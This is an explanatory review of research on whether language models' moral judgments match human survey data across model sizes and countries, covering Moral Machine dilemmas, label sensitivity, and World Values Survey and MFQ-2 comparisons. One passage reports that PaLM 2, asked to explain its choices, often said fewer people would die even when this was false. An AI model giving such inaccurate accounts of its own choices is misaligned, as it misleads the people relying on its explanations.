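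Some countries also influence the worldwide weights far more than others. The team compared 130 countries, which had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, and found three broad clusters of countries. An Eastern cluster, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a weaker preference for the young than the Western one. A Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries, had a stronger preference for the young, for women and for the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

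Takemoto compared models only with the worldwide average, which leans toward Western visitors, and notes that the trend may differ for particular regions. A typical 1-billion-parameter model is 1.39 from that average, and a typical 1,000-billion-parameter model is 0.71 from it. If a country's weights are a distance d from the average, the smaller model is at least 1.39 − d from the country's weights, and the larger model is at most 0.71 + d from them. The larger model is therefore certain to be closer if d is below 0.34, as it would be for a country that differed from the average by 0.1 on all nine weights (d = 0.3).

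A thousandfold increase in size probably brings models closer to the judgments of many countries, though not necessarily by the same amount. The guarantee is much weaker for smaller increases. Going from 100 billion to 1,000 billion parameters guarantees closer agreement only for countries with d below 0.09, so a model could approach the worldwide average while moving away from a country in the Eastern cluster. The language of the prompt can also change models' choices in such dilemmas.

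Some critics doubt that the weights describe what people want. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran studies with a revised design and concluded that people appeared to want lives treated unequally because of how the Moral Machine posed its dilemmas. Visitors had to pick one group to die, so someone who thought a car should ignore age and status could not say so. The analysis of models also discards refusals. In 2024, Takemoto excluded the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because it gave almost no valid answers. If Bigman and Gray are right, a model that refuses to rank people by status might be closer to public opinion than one that matches the human weight of 0.3.

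### Answers that depend on the labels

A model might also choose "Case 1" because of its label, regardless of what happens in the dilemma. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave four open models the same dilemmas in 16 formats. They replaced the case labels with "(A)" and "(B)", changed the order of the options, altered the punctuation and made other edits that should not matter. They also gave the models easy questions in which one option killed a group and the other spared it.

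| Model | Answers changed by new labels | Same answer in all 16 formats | Easy questions correct, case labels | Easy questions correct, letter labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 53% | 0% | 90% | 51% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38% | 0.01% | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 1.3% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 20% | 12.6% | 99% | 94% |

The largest model was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only about one dilemma in eight. This standard is strict, since one changed answer counts as failure and random answers would pass only 0.003% of the time. Still, changing only the labels reversed a fifth of the model's answers.

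The stability of Llama 3.1's answers depended on which feature the dilemma varied. Oh and Demberg also used dilemmas that differed in only one feature and checked whether three formats produced the same answer. Random answers would disagree at least once in 75% of cases. Llama 3.1's answers disagreed in 16% of cases that set humans against pets, 22% of those about group size, 59% of those about age and 70% of those about gender. The model apparently had reliable preferences for saving humans and for saving more lives. Its answers about gender were close to random, and its answers about age were not much more consistent, although one of people's strongest preferences is about age.

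Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. Random instability leaves a model's weights closer to zero, because errors in both directions largely cancel over thousands of dilemmas, so it would not create a false scaling law on its own. They also found a more serious problem, which is that the program that generated the dilemmas for Takemoto's 2024 study did not distribute the features evenly between the two labels.

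In the dilemmas about group size, for example, Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times out of 8,342. A model that ignored the content and always answered "Case 1" would have chosen the larger group 75% of the time and received a weight of about 0.5 for saving more lives, which is close to the human value. It would also have appeared to favour pets, old people and men. Passengers and pedestrians always appeared in the same order when they were set against each other, so a preference for one group can't be distinguished from a preference for a label.

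This may explain the odd 2024 finding that Google's PaLM 2 tended to spare smaller groups, humans, women, people of lower status and the less fit. Always choosing Case 2 in the uneven set would produce the same combination. When Takemoto asked the model to explain such choices, it often replied that fewer people would die, even when this was false.

The 2026 scaling study follows the 2024 procedure for generating dilemmas and describes no rebalancing. If the imbalance remained, it would make the curve too steep. On the unbalanced dilemmas, a model that always picked one label would have a distance from people of at least about 1.6, because it would seem to have strong preferences that people lack. The same model would have weights of about zero and a distance of 1.1 or 1.2 if the dilemmas were balanced. Small models appear to depend most on labels, so the imbalance would increase their distance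 the most.

Correcting it would probably not remove the trend. Neither random answers nor a fixed habit of picking one label can produce a distance of 0.7, which typical models near 1,000 billion parameters reach, so the larger models must be responding to the content in a way that partly matches people. With balanced dilemmas, Oh and Demberg also found more consistent preferences in Llama 3.1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in several smaller models. The evidence is therefore stronger for larger models agreeing more with the human average than for the exponent of −0.10. But some of the improvement is probably in answering the question at all, since on the easy questions with letter labels, Llama 2 chose to let people live no more often than chance.

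### Sacrifice and impartial help

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, tested 15 models on utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. They used an existing psychological scale of nine statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). To reduce the effect of wording, they averaged each model's answers over six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the order of the answer options.

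Five of the statements concern impartial beneficence, such as whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could help others a great deal. Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether innocent people must sometimes die to save a larger number. The comparison group was 282 members of the public. Three pairs of open models show how answers changed with size:

| Group or model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
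|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 5.49 | Too inconsistent |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (larger) | 4.21 | 2.11 |
| Yi, 6 billion | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 4.63 | Too inconsistent |

On impartial beneficence, the larger model's answers were closer to people's in all three pairs. The small models endorsed demanding sacrifices for strangers far more than the public did, and the larger ones were more moderate. Marraffini and colleagues found the same general pattern across their full set of models.

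Agreement with the public on instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help others, shows no such improvement with model size. Mistral 7B was the closest of all the models to public opinion, at 0.09 points away, while the larger Mixtral was 1.20 points away. GPT-4 was further from public opinion than GPT-3.5, and Claude 3 Opus was closer than Claude 3 Haiku, but the sizes of these four models are undisclosed. Most models rejected instrumental harm more strongly than the public does. Developers train assistants to avoid endorsing harm, which could explain why this gap exists and why it doesn't close as models grow, but the study did not test this.

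Larger models also still differed from people in most respects. Of the 25 measurements that were consistent enough to interpret, 22 differed significantly from the public average. The exceptions were GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on impartial beneficence, and Mistral 7B on instrumental harm.

The public sample was small, and about 80% of its members had attended college. Marraffini and colleagues cite a much larger survey that used the same scale with 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries. It found similar averages of 3.88 for impartial beneficence and 3.38 for instrumental harm. The larger model in each pair is also closer to the Latin American average for impartial beneficence, so the gain on that measure is not confined to the original sample.

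## Country averages in world attitude surveys

The Moral Machine studies compared models with a single worldwide average, so they did not test whether models can predict how moral opinion differs between countries. Researchers can test this with the World Values Survey (WVS) and Pew's morality questions, which provide each country's average on each issue. They get a score from the model for each country-issue pair, such as divorce in Egypt, and correlate the scores with the survey averages. The 55 countries and 19 issues usually taken from the WVS give about a thousand pairs.

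### From word probabilities to moral scores

An assistant can simply give a number when asked. Older models only continue a text, so researchers have to infer a rating from the words they are likely to produce. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, began a sentence such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" and compared the probabilities of two opposite endings. The score is the logarithm of their ratio:

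score = ln(P("right") / P("wrong"))

If a model gives "right" a probability of 0.004 and "wrong" 0.002 for one country, the score is ln(0.004/0.002), or about 0.69. If the probabilities for another country are 0.001 and 0.004, the score is about −1.39, which counts as a prediction that divorce is less accepted there. Ramezani and Xu averaged the scores from five pairs of endings, including "morally good" and "morally bad".

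The method uses only the probability of the last word, which is a weakness. In four of the pairs, that word expresses the judgment, but "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" both end in "justifiable". For that pair, the score measures how predictable "justifiable" is after "always" compared with "never", which may have little to do with morals.

### What the country's name adds

Ramezani and Xu tested three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 774 million parameters, and a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They also gave GPT-3 a multiple-choice question about what people in each country believe. Then they repeated the test without naming any country, so it measured only how accurately a model predicts differences between issues.

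| Model and method | WVS, country named | WVS, no country | Pew, country named | Pew, no country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, word probabilities | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

GPT-3 is more than 200 times as large as GPT-2 Large, and its correlation with the WVS is twice as high. But OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on far more text and tuned it to follow instructions, so size is only one possible reason for the gain. Most of the gain appears even without country names, so GPT-3 was better mainly at predicting which acts people condemn in general, and only slightly better at predicting how their views differ between countries.

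Country names helped much more on Pew's eight issues. These include alcohol, divorce and sex outside marriage, on which countries differ more than on theft or violence. Memorization may also have helped, since GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website. But its scores and country ranking differed from the published ones, so it had not simply memorized the results.

The wording of the prompt affected correlations with the World Values Survey more than the choice of model did. When Ramezani and Xu changed the prompt's opening to "People in [country] believe", GPT-3's correlation dropped from 0.41 to 0.08, and GPT-2 Large's from 0.21 to −0.07. On the Pew questions, the same change raised GPT-3's correlation slightly, to 0.54.

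The models were more accurate for rich Western countries than for other countries, and more accurate for Europe, North America and Oceania than for Africa, Asia and South America. This pattern held when Ramezani and Xu drew equal numbers of countries from each group. In the survey, European and North American averages correlate at 0.94, so a model that had learned only American norms would also predict European averages well.

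Outside the rich West, GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people find abortion, casual sex, political violence and wife beating, among other things. In rich Western countries, it underestimated acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage. Ramezani and Xu suggest that English text may link political violence with certain countries because it reports violence there, and that this link could lead a model to predict that people there approve of it. They could not tell whether the training text contains too little about other countries' norms or describes them mainly from outsiders' perspectives.

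### Training a small model on survey answers

Ramezani and Xu then trained the smallest GPT-2 on the surveys. They turned individual answers into sentences, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable", and used 100 sentences for each pair of country and issue. To test whether the model could generalize, they held back about a fifth of the data in three ways.

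| Held back from training | WVS, before | WVS, after | Pew, before | Pew, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Whole issues | 0.29 | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.73 |

A model with 117 million parameters, trained on survey data, did far better on pairs it had not seen than GPT-3 did without such data. At least for these early models, information about the people concerned helped more than making the model a thousand times larger.

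A model can score well on a country it has never seen by repeating each issue's average from the other countries, so the figures for new countries are less impressive than they look. Predicting a country's answers on a new issue is harder because the model has to infer them from that country's answers on other issues. The WVS correlation of 0.51 on new issues is an improvement, but it is based on only four issues.

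Training GPT-2 on the surveys made it less accurate at predicting English speakers' moral judgments. Ramezani and Xu compared its scores with ratings of 100 acts by English speakers, about half of them in Europe and North America. The correlation was 0.80 before training, but only 0.70 to 0.72 for the versions trained on the WVS and 0.61 to 0.67 for those trained on Pew. They describe this as a trade-off between knowing many cultures' norms and knowing English-speaking ones. It could also be ordinary forgetting, which often happens when developers train a small model on a narrow set of sentences, and a larger model might retain both kinds of knowledge. Training improved GPT-2's predictions of the survey averages for every group of countries, but they were still more accurate for Western ones.

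### One moral dimension where the survey has two

In a 2024 study, Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4 to estimate the average rating of 18 issues in 63 countries, on the survey's scale from 1 to 10. They compared the estimates with combined data from the WVS and its sister survey, the European Values Study. They normalized the scores within each issue to remove differences in average rating between issues, which are the easy part to predict.

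The overall correlation was 0.47, slightly above GPT-3's 0.41 in the earlier study, but it is a much stronger result because it reflects only differences between countries. Accuracy ranged from 0.90 for homosexuality to 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport.

Strimling and colleagues split the countries into richer and poorer groups at a national income of $4,255 per person, so the richer group includes many middle-income countries. They also split the issues into personal-sexual ones and ones they call violent-dishonest. The personal-sexual issues are abortion, divorce, euthanasia, homosexuality, casual sex, prostitution, sex before marriage and suicide. The ten violent-dishonest issues include theft, bribery, tax cheating, wife beating and political violence.

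| Issues | 42 richer countries | 21 poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Personal-sexual | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Violent-dishonest | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The last figure is .16 in the paper's abstract but negative in the results section, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.03. The negative sign means that, among poorer countries, GPT-4 tended to predict more tolerance of violence and dishonesty where people were slightly less tolerant.

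The top row is close to an average of the two rows below it, weighted by the number of issues. The 0.16 for poorer countries therefore combines fairly good predictions about sex and family with worse-than-chance predictions about crime and violence. Income still makes a difference within each domain, but a smaller one than the type of issue does. Some of the income difference could arise because the countries in one group are more alike.

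To find out why, Strimling and colleagues used factor analysis. This technique looks for a small number of underlying scores per country that would explain why some issues rise and fall together. An issue's loading shows how closely it follows one of these scores, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a perfect reversal. Six of the issues show the pattern:

| Issue | Survey, factor 1 | Survey, factor 2 | GPT-4, single factor |
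|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.95 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Divorce | 0.91 | −0.12 | 0.97 |
| Stealing property | 0.15 | 0.97 | −0.83 |
| Accepting a bribe | 0.11 | 0.97 | −0.85 |
| Parents beating children | −0.32 | 0.51 | −0.95 |
| Death penalty | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.71 |

Two factors explain 78% of the variation in the survey, while one factor is enough for GPT-4's estimates. In the survey, a country's acceptance of divorce is almost unrelated to its acceptance of theft, and the correlation between the two domains is 0.14 and not significant. In GPT-4's estimates the correlation is −0.86, so countries rated as more accepting of divorce tend to be rated as less accepting of theft.

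Strimling and colleagues suspected that this single line runs from conservative to liberal, so they asked GPT-4 to rate how liberal each country is from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated at 0.93 with GPT-4's own estimates for personal-sexual issues and at −0.85 with those for violent-dishonest ones. They also correlated at 0.84 with the survey's country averages on personal-sexual issues, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4's estimates on the same issues, averaged by country. The eight separate estimates therefore predicted a country's overall position on these issues hardly better than a single rating of how liberal the country is.

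For violent-dishonest issues, the liberalism ratings did not predict the survey results (correlation −0.13). GPT-4 gave Armenia and the Philippines almost the same average on these issues, although they are the two countries furthest apart in the survey.

Sampling noise is too small to explain the result for theft, even though countries differ less on theft than on sex. The country averages for theft have a standard deviation of about half a point on the ten-point scale. With 1,200 respondents per country and a standard deviation of 2 points among individual answers, the standard error of each average would be about 0.06 points.

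More seriously, the second factor may not measure morals at all. People in some countries may avoid the bottom of a rating scale, or may be less frank with an interviewer about bribes. But a general habit like that should also affect answers about divorce, which hardly loads on the second factor. The grouping of issues is also questionable. Strimling and colleagues based it on GPT-4's loadings, which put the death penalty with theft and bribery, although the survey data offer little support for this.

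### Twenty models and no clear effect of size

A broader comparison should show whether larger models do better. The one in which Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, outscored a Llama model almost eight times as large came from Utrecht University and covered 20 models. For the open models it used word probabilities, as Ramezani and Xu had. Five families include models of more than one size:

| Family | Smaller model | WVS correlation | Larger model | WVS correlation |
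|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 0.21 | 774 million | 0.01 |
| OPT (Meta) | 125 million | 0.02 | 350 million | −0.16 |
| Qwen | 0.5 billion | −0.41 | 72 billion | −0.08 |
| Llama 3 and 3.3 | 8 billion | 0.16 | 70 billion | 0.04 |
| Falcon (3 and original) | 7 billion | −0.31 | 40 billion | 0.39 |

The larger model did worse in three of the five families. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had the lowest score among the largest models, −0.33, and scored −0.60 on the Pew questions. OpenAI's models were near the top, at 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. But OpenAI's interface did not supply the probabilities, so the researchers instead asked the chat models for a number from −1 to 1. The gap between GPT-4o and Llama could come from this difference in method as easily as from the models.

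The negative correlations are a reason to distrust the method. Taken literally, a score of −0.60 means that Llama 2 had learned the world's moral opinions and reversed them. The probabilities more likely reflected something else, such as how often certain words follow one another. Another reason for distrust is that GPT-2 Large's correlations differed between two tests that used similar prompts and the same surveys. They were 0.21 on the WVS and 0.47 on Pew in Ramezani and Xu's test, but 0.01 and −0.26 in this one.

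In *EvalMORAAL*, the same group (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) later got very different results from some of the same models. They told each model to recall the main norms about an issue in a country, reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and then give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged five answers for each country and issue. They also computed scores from word probabilities, using partly different endings.

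| Model | Earlier WVS correlation | Later, word probabilities | Later, rating after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Llama 3.3 went from almost no agreement to substantial agreement, so its earlier score is weak evidence of what the model had learned. Asking for a rating gave a higher correlation than word probabilities for all 20 models on both surveys. The probability scores in *EvalMORAAL* also need some caution, because they include figures for Anthropic's Claude models, whose public interface does not supply word probabilities.

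With the better method, an effect of size does appear within each developer's range:

| Models, from smaller to larger | WVS | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral Large | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 0.84, 0.89 | 0.83, 0.88 |
| o1-mini, o1-preview | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.84, 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 0.69, 0.73, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.85, 0.89 |

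Every step up in size brings a higher correlation on both surveys. This is the best evidence in these studies that size helps, though the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are undisclosed, so they are ordered by how the companies market them. The gain can be small: a more than twentyfold increase in Llama's size raised its correlation on the WVS by only 0.02. Differences between developers are often larger. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, for example, reached 0.83, well above the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

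These are pooled correlations, so some or all of the improvement could be in ranking issues, as it mostly was for GPT-3.

### Western and non-Western countries

In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues compared 20 models with survey answers and found an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the models accounted for, which was about two thirds in Western regions and a little over a third elsewhere. Agreement was lowest in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. All prompts were in English, which may have put some of the multilingual models at a disadvantage.

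This is a gap in accuracy averaged over all 20 models, so it doesn't show whether accuracy improves more with model size for one group than for the other.

Which issues look hardest depends on the measure. For the best three models, the average error was 0.22 on stealing property and 0.31 on homosexuality, on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet GPT-4 in the Strimling study ranked countries almost perfectly on homosexuality and poorly on crime. Nearly every country condemns theft, so a model that gives them all a low score makes small errors even if it ranks them poorly. On homosexuality, a model can rank countries correctly and still misjudge the distances between them. Political violence had the largest errors, at 0.41 for the best models and 0.60 for the weakest group.

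### Do models know which issues divide countries?

A model could also predict how much countries disagree on an issue without predicting which country holds which view. Ramezani and Xu measured how widely each issue's scores spread across countries and tested whether issues with a wider spread in the survey also had a wider spread in the model. On the WVS, the correlation was 0.58 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.73 for the medium one. It was not significant for GPT-3, the largest model, whose scores wrongly showed theft as more divisive than abortion.

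A later study did not reproduce the encouraging results for GPT-2. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (July 2025) ran nearly the same test and found a correlation of −0.20 for the medium GPT-2. None of their five models had a significant correlation on either survey. The difference is probably due to wording, because they averaged two sentence templates, whereas Ramezani and Xu had reported the more successful one. Ramezani and Xu's own figure for the medium GPT-2 was −0.36 with the "People in [country] believe" template alone.

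The July study also reports that models shrink the differences between countries. Across the WVS issues, the average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. On homosexuality, the variance was 0.209 in the survey and 0.002 in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Some shrinkage is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because the models' scores are differences between log-probabilities, which have no natural unit. Their variance relative to the survey's therefore depends on how the researchers rescale them. The same problem affects the finding that models rate most issues as more acceptable than people do.

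Two other tests in the study avoid this problem. In one, Mohammadi and colleagues sorted countries into groups with similar views, once using the survey and once using each model's scores. They then measured how well the two groupings matched, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best result was 0.29, from Qwen on the WVS, and most were close to 0. In the other test, they asked models whether people in two countries judged an issue similarly. Accuracy was between 48% and 51%, about the same as guessing, and two of the five models gave almost the same answer every time.

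The group found no convincing effect of size. But its models had only 125 million to 774 million parameters, so the result can't be extended to models a hundred or a thousand times larger.

The survey averages in these studies contain some errors because of how the researchers handled missing answers. Suppose a fifth of a country's respondents decline a question and the rest average 3 on the ten-point scale. The sensible average is 3. *EvalMORAAL* counts each missing answer as 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is the midpoint, so the average rises to the equivalent of 3.5. The July study counts it as 0 on the original scale, which is below "never justifiable", so the average falls to 2.4. People probably skip questions about sex more often in some countries than in others, so either method can distort comparisons between countries. *EvalMORAAL* also has 17 more pairs of country and issue than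 Ramezani and Xu had from the same 55 countries, probably because it scores questions that interviewers never asked in some places as neutral.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found compression in a more recent model, GPT-4o-mini. They gave it the survey questions word for word, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country, and had it answer from 1 to 10, a scale that needs no conversion. They named no country and asked for no prediction, so the answers are the model's own judgments. These agreed best with public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. In the model's answers, WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together than in the survey, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

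The pattern differed by type of issue, as it had for GPT-4. On abortion, divorce and similar matters, GPT-4o-mini's answers clustered around the levels typical of WEIRD countries. Its answers on bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging were almost equally harsh in every language, and harsher than people's. When GPT-4 was asked to predict what others think, its answers on these issues had instead varied between countries according to how liberal each one is. On political violence, Vicario and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers were generally more permissive than the public's and varied more from country to country than real opinion does.

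## Moral values questionnaires across nations

Researchers have also tested models on general values instead of particular acts. They gave language models the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and compared the results with average human responses from up to 48 countries.

### From 36 answers to a national profile

One of the six authority statements is about whether a strong leader is good for society. On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers the six with 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 has an authority score of 24/6 = 4. A country's authority score is the average of these scores over a national sample. Scoring care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and purity in the same way gives the country a profile of six numbers.

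A model's estimate for a country is also a set of six numbers. Researchers can compare the two sets value by value, or combine the six gaps into one Euclidean distance. If a model is 0.5 points too low on every value, the distance is √(6 × 0.5²), or about 1.22. The distance is the same if the model is 0.5 points too high on every value, so it doesn't show the direction of the error.

Two people can endorse the same general value and still judge an act differently. For example, both may care strongly about suffering but disagree about abortion because they disagree about who suffers. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, which used the older version of the questionnaire and a rival one, found that general values also predict behavior rather poorly. A model could therefore estimate Morocco's values profile well and still predict incorrectly what Moroccans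 think of divorce.

National profiles are comparable only if people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers in every country. Atari and colleagues describe a comparison of Iranians and Americans in which the older questionnaire did not meet this condition. Even the grouping of its items into five values did not hold in both countries. Some items were also hard to translate into Farsi, such as one about calling acts wrong because they are unnatural.

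For the MFQ-2, the team wrote 116 new statements and tested them in India and the United States, then in Iran, and finally in Ecuador and China. They dropped statements that most people answered at one end of the scale, or whose answers did not correlate with answers to others meant to measure the same value. This cut the list to 90, 71, 50, and finally 36 statements. In the 19 populations of the main study, the questionnaire did well on reliability and comparability, but the relationships among the six values varied across cultures.

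Some of the scores are also less precise than others. *The immorality of too much money*, which used the MFQ-2 in 20 nations, reports how consistently people answered the statements behind each score. The maximum is 1, and 0.70 is the usual minimum for acceptable consistency. Consistency for care was 0.86 in Argentina and 0.88 in Belgium, but for purity it was only 0.68 in both. The purity statements range from virginity to natural medicines, so two countries can have the same purity score for different reasons.

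### Estimates for 48 countries

Zewail and colleagues published the largest comparison with models, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, in March 2026. They had reason to expect larger errors outside the West, because their coauthor Atari had earlier found that models tend to repeat the values of WEIRD societies (UMass Amherst, *Mohammad Atari Discusses Research on the Morality of AI*).

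According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the team asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would rate each statement, and compared the estimates with the ratings of the 90,802 survey participants. They asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. A round covering 48 countries and 36 statements, with each question asked ten times, gives 17,280 answers, so they apparently ran six rounds, perhaps with six versions of the models. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini Pro.

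The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Estimated profiles differed most from actual ones in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations, and they underestimated equality and purity in most nations, especially the less Westernized ones.

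Zewail and her co-authors call this stereotyping. But a model could make the same errors by hardly distinguishing between countries at all. Suppose that the average over all six values is 3.5 in country A and 4.1 in country B, and that three models make these invented estimates:

| | Country A | Country B | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's actual average | 3.5 | 4.1 | | |
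| Model that sees no difference | 3.8 | 3.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model that sees too small a difference | 3.7 | 3.9 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Model with the wrong order | 4.0 | 3.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

All three models overestimate moral concern in A and underestimate it in B. Only the last model rates people in B as less morally concerned than people in A, which is what "stereotyping" suggests. The model in the middle row still ranks the countries correctly.

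Zewail's account of the early results fits the flat pattern best. She told Sales (2025), in a university profile of the laboratory, that the models seemed to predict the same level of endorsement everywhere. If so, the main failure is low between-country accuracy, and the models underestimate ratings in Nigeria and Morocco because people there gave higher ratings than the models' standard answer. A correlation across countries, calculated separately for each value, would distinguish the three cases.

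Dolan reports that the models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations when prompted in languages other than English. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into Arabic, Spanish, Urdu and other languages, and prompted the models in the same languages. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, also gave models the MFQ-2 in eight languages, though the effect of language is clearer in studies of everyday norms.

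Zewail's team repeated the test with another questionnaire, based on Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. They again found large errors for non-Western populations, using data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

The team also looked for country characteristics that correlated with accuracy. Atari told Dolan that models may estimate values better where the press is freer, as in the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could give a model more honest text to learn from. But these countries are also rich and Western, so we can't tell from a correlation with press freedom across 48 countries which of these characteristics matters.

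People also make mistakes when they predict how a group will answer. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, participants answered part of the older questionnaire as they thought a typical conservative would. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the relevance of harm an average of 2.46, while actual conservatives averaged 3.43. If people can be off by almost a point about a familiar political group, the average American might do no better than GPT-4o on Morocco. Testing that would require human guesses about the same 48 countries.

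### Little evidence on improvement between versions

GPT-4o, the newest of the three named GPT models, was still more accurate for Western nations, according to the map in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026).

That doesn't show whether predictions improved more for some populations than others. Suppose the error fell from 0.9 to 0.6 for Nigeria and from 0.4 to 0.3 for Canada. The newer model's error would still be twice as large for Nigeria, even though it had fallen three times as much there. Identifying which populations gained requires each version's error in each region, and even those figures would measure progress by release date, not by model size.

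The models were also old by the time the paper appeared. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, almost two years earlier, and has since replaced it several times. The results are good evidence of a bias in that generation of models, but weaker evidence about current ones.

### Rating habits and online samples

Every statement in the MFQ-2 affirms a value, so people who tend to agree with statements of any kind, or to choose the top of the scale, score higher on all six values. If these habits are more common in Nigeria than in Canada, a model that correctly judged the real strength of people's concerns in both countries would seem to underestimate it in Nigeria. Translating the questions does not remove these habits, and the second questionnaire also relies on people's own ratings.

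*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* finds that models generally overestimate care and underestimate purity. A habit of agreeing can't explain both errors, because it raises both scores. Researchers can correct for rating habits by subtracting a country's average over all six values from each of its scores. A country with 4.5 for care and 3.5 for purity then has the same adjusted scores as one with 4.0 and 3.0, if the second country's other four scores are also half a point lower. The correction also removes any real difference between countries in overall moral concern.

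The samples are another weak point. The MFQ-2's developers acknowledged that their participants in each country were people "educated enough to complete the surveys online", as the psychology news site PsyPost reported. Zewail's team also collected their main data online, but they weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. Weighting by age is useful because scores can differ between age groups. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) found that the oldest adults in American and British samples scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Too many young respondents would make a country look less concerned with these values than it is.

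But weighting by age and sex can't correct for education or internet access. People without either may well care more about authority and purity than those who answer online surveys. If so, the true averages for Nigeria and Morocco are higher than the measured ones, which means the models underestimated them by more than the study found and are less accurate outside the West than they appear.

### Small and large models in 19 populations

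*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) tested the effect of size more directly, using a small and a large model from each of three developers: Meta (Llama), the French company Mistral, and Alibaba (Qwen). All six models were available by the end of 2024. The persona prompts named only the culture, and each model completed the MFQ-2 questionnaire 50 times for each of 19 populations.

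The table gives the average difference between each model's answers and people's, with the smaller model first. The figures for groups of countries are averages of Münker's results for individual countries.

| Populations | Llama, 8 to 70 billion | Mistral, 7 to 123 billion | Qwen, 7 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (5) | 1.65 to 1.98 | 3.57 to 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.96 |
| Africa (5) | 0.96 to 1.39 | 4.02 to 0.60 | 0.86 to 0.67 |
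| Latin America (5) | 1.93 to 2.18 | 3.31 to 1.52 | 0.78 to 1.41 |
| Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | 1.12 to 1.84 | 4.02 to 0.75 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| New Zealand | 2.28 to 2.49 | 2.00 to 1.35 | 0.93 to 1.58 |
| Japan | 3.84 to 4.34 | 1.71 to 2.82 | 1.92 to 3.19 |
| All 19 | 1.64 to 2.01 | 3.49 to 1.04 | 0.82 to 1.14 |

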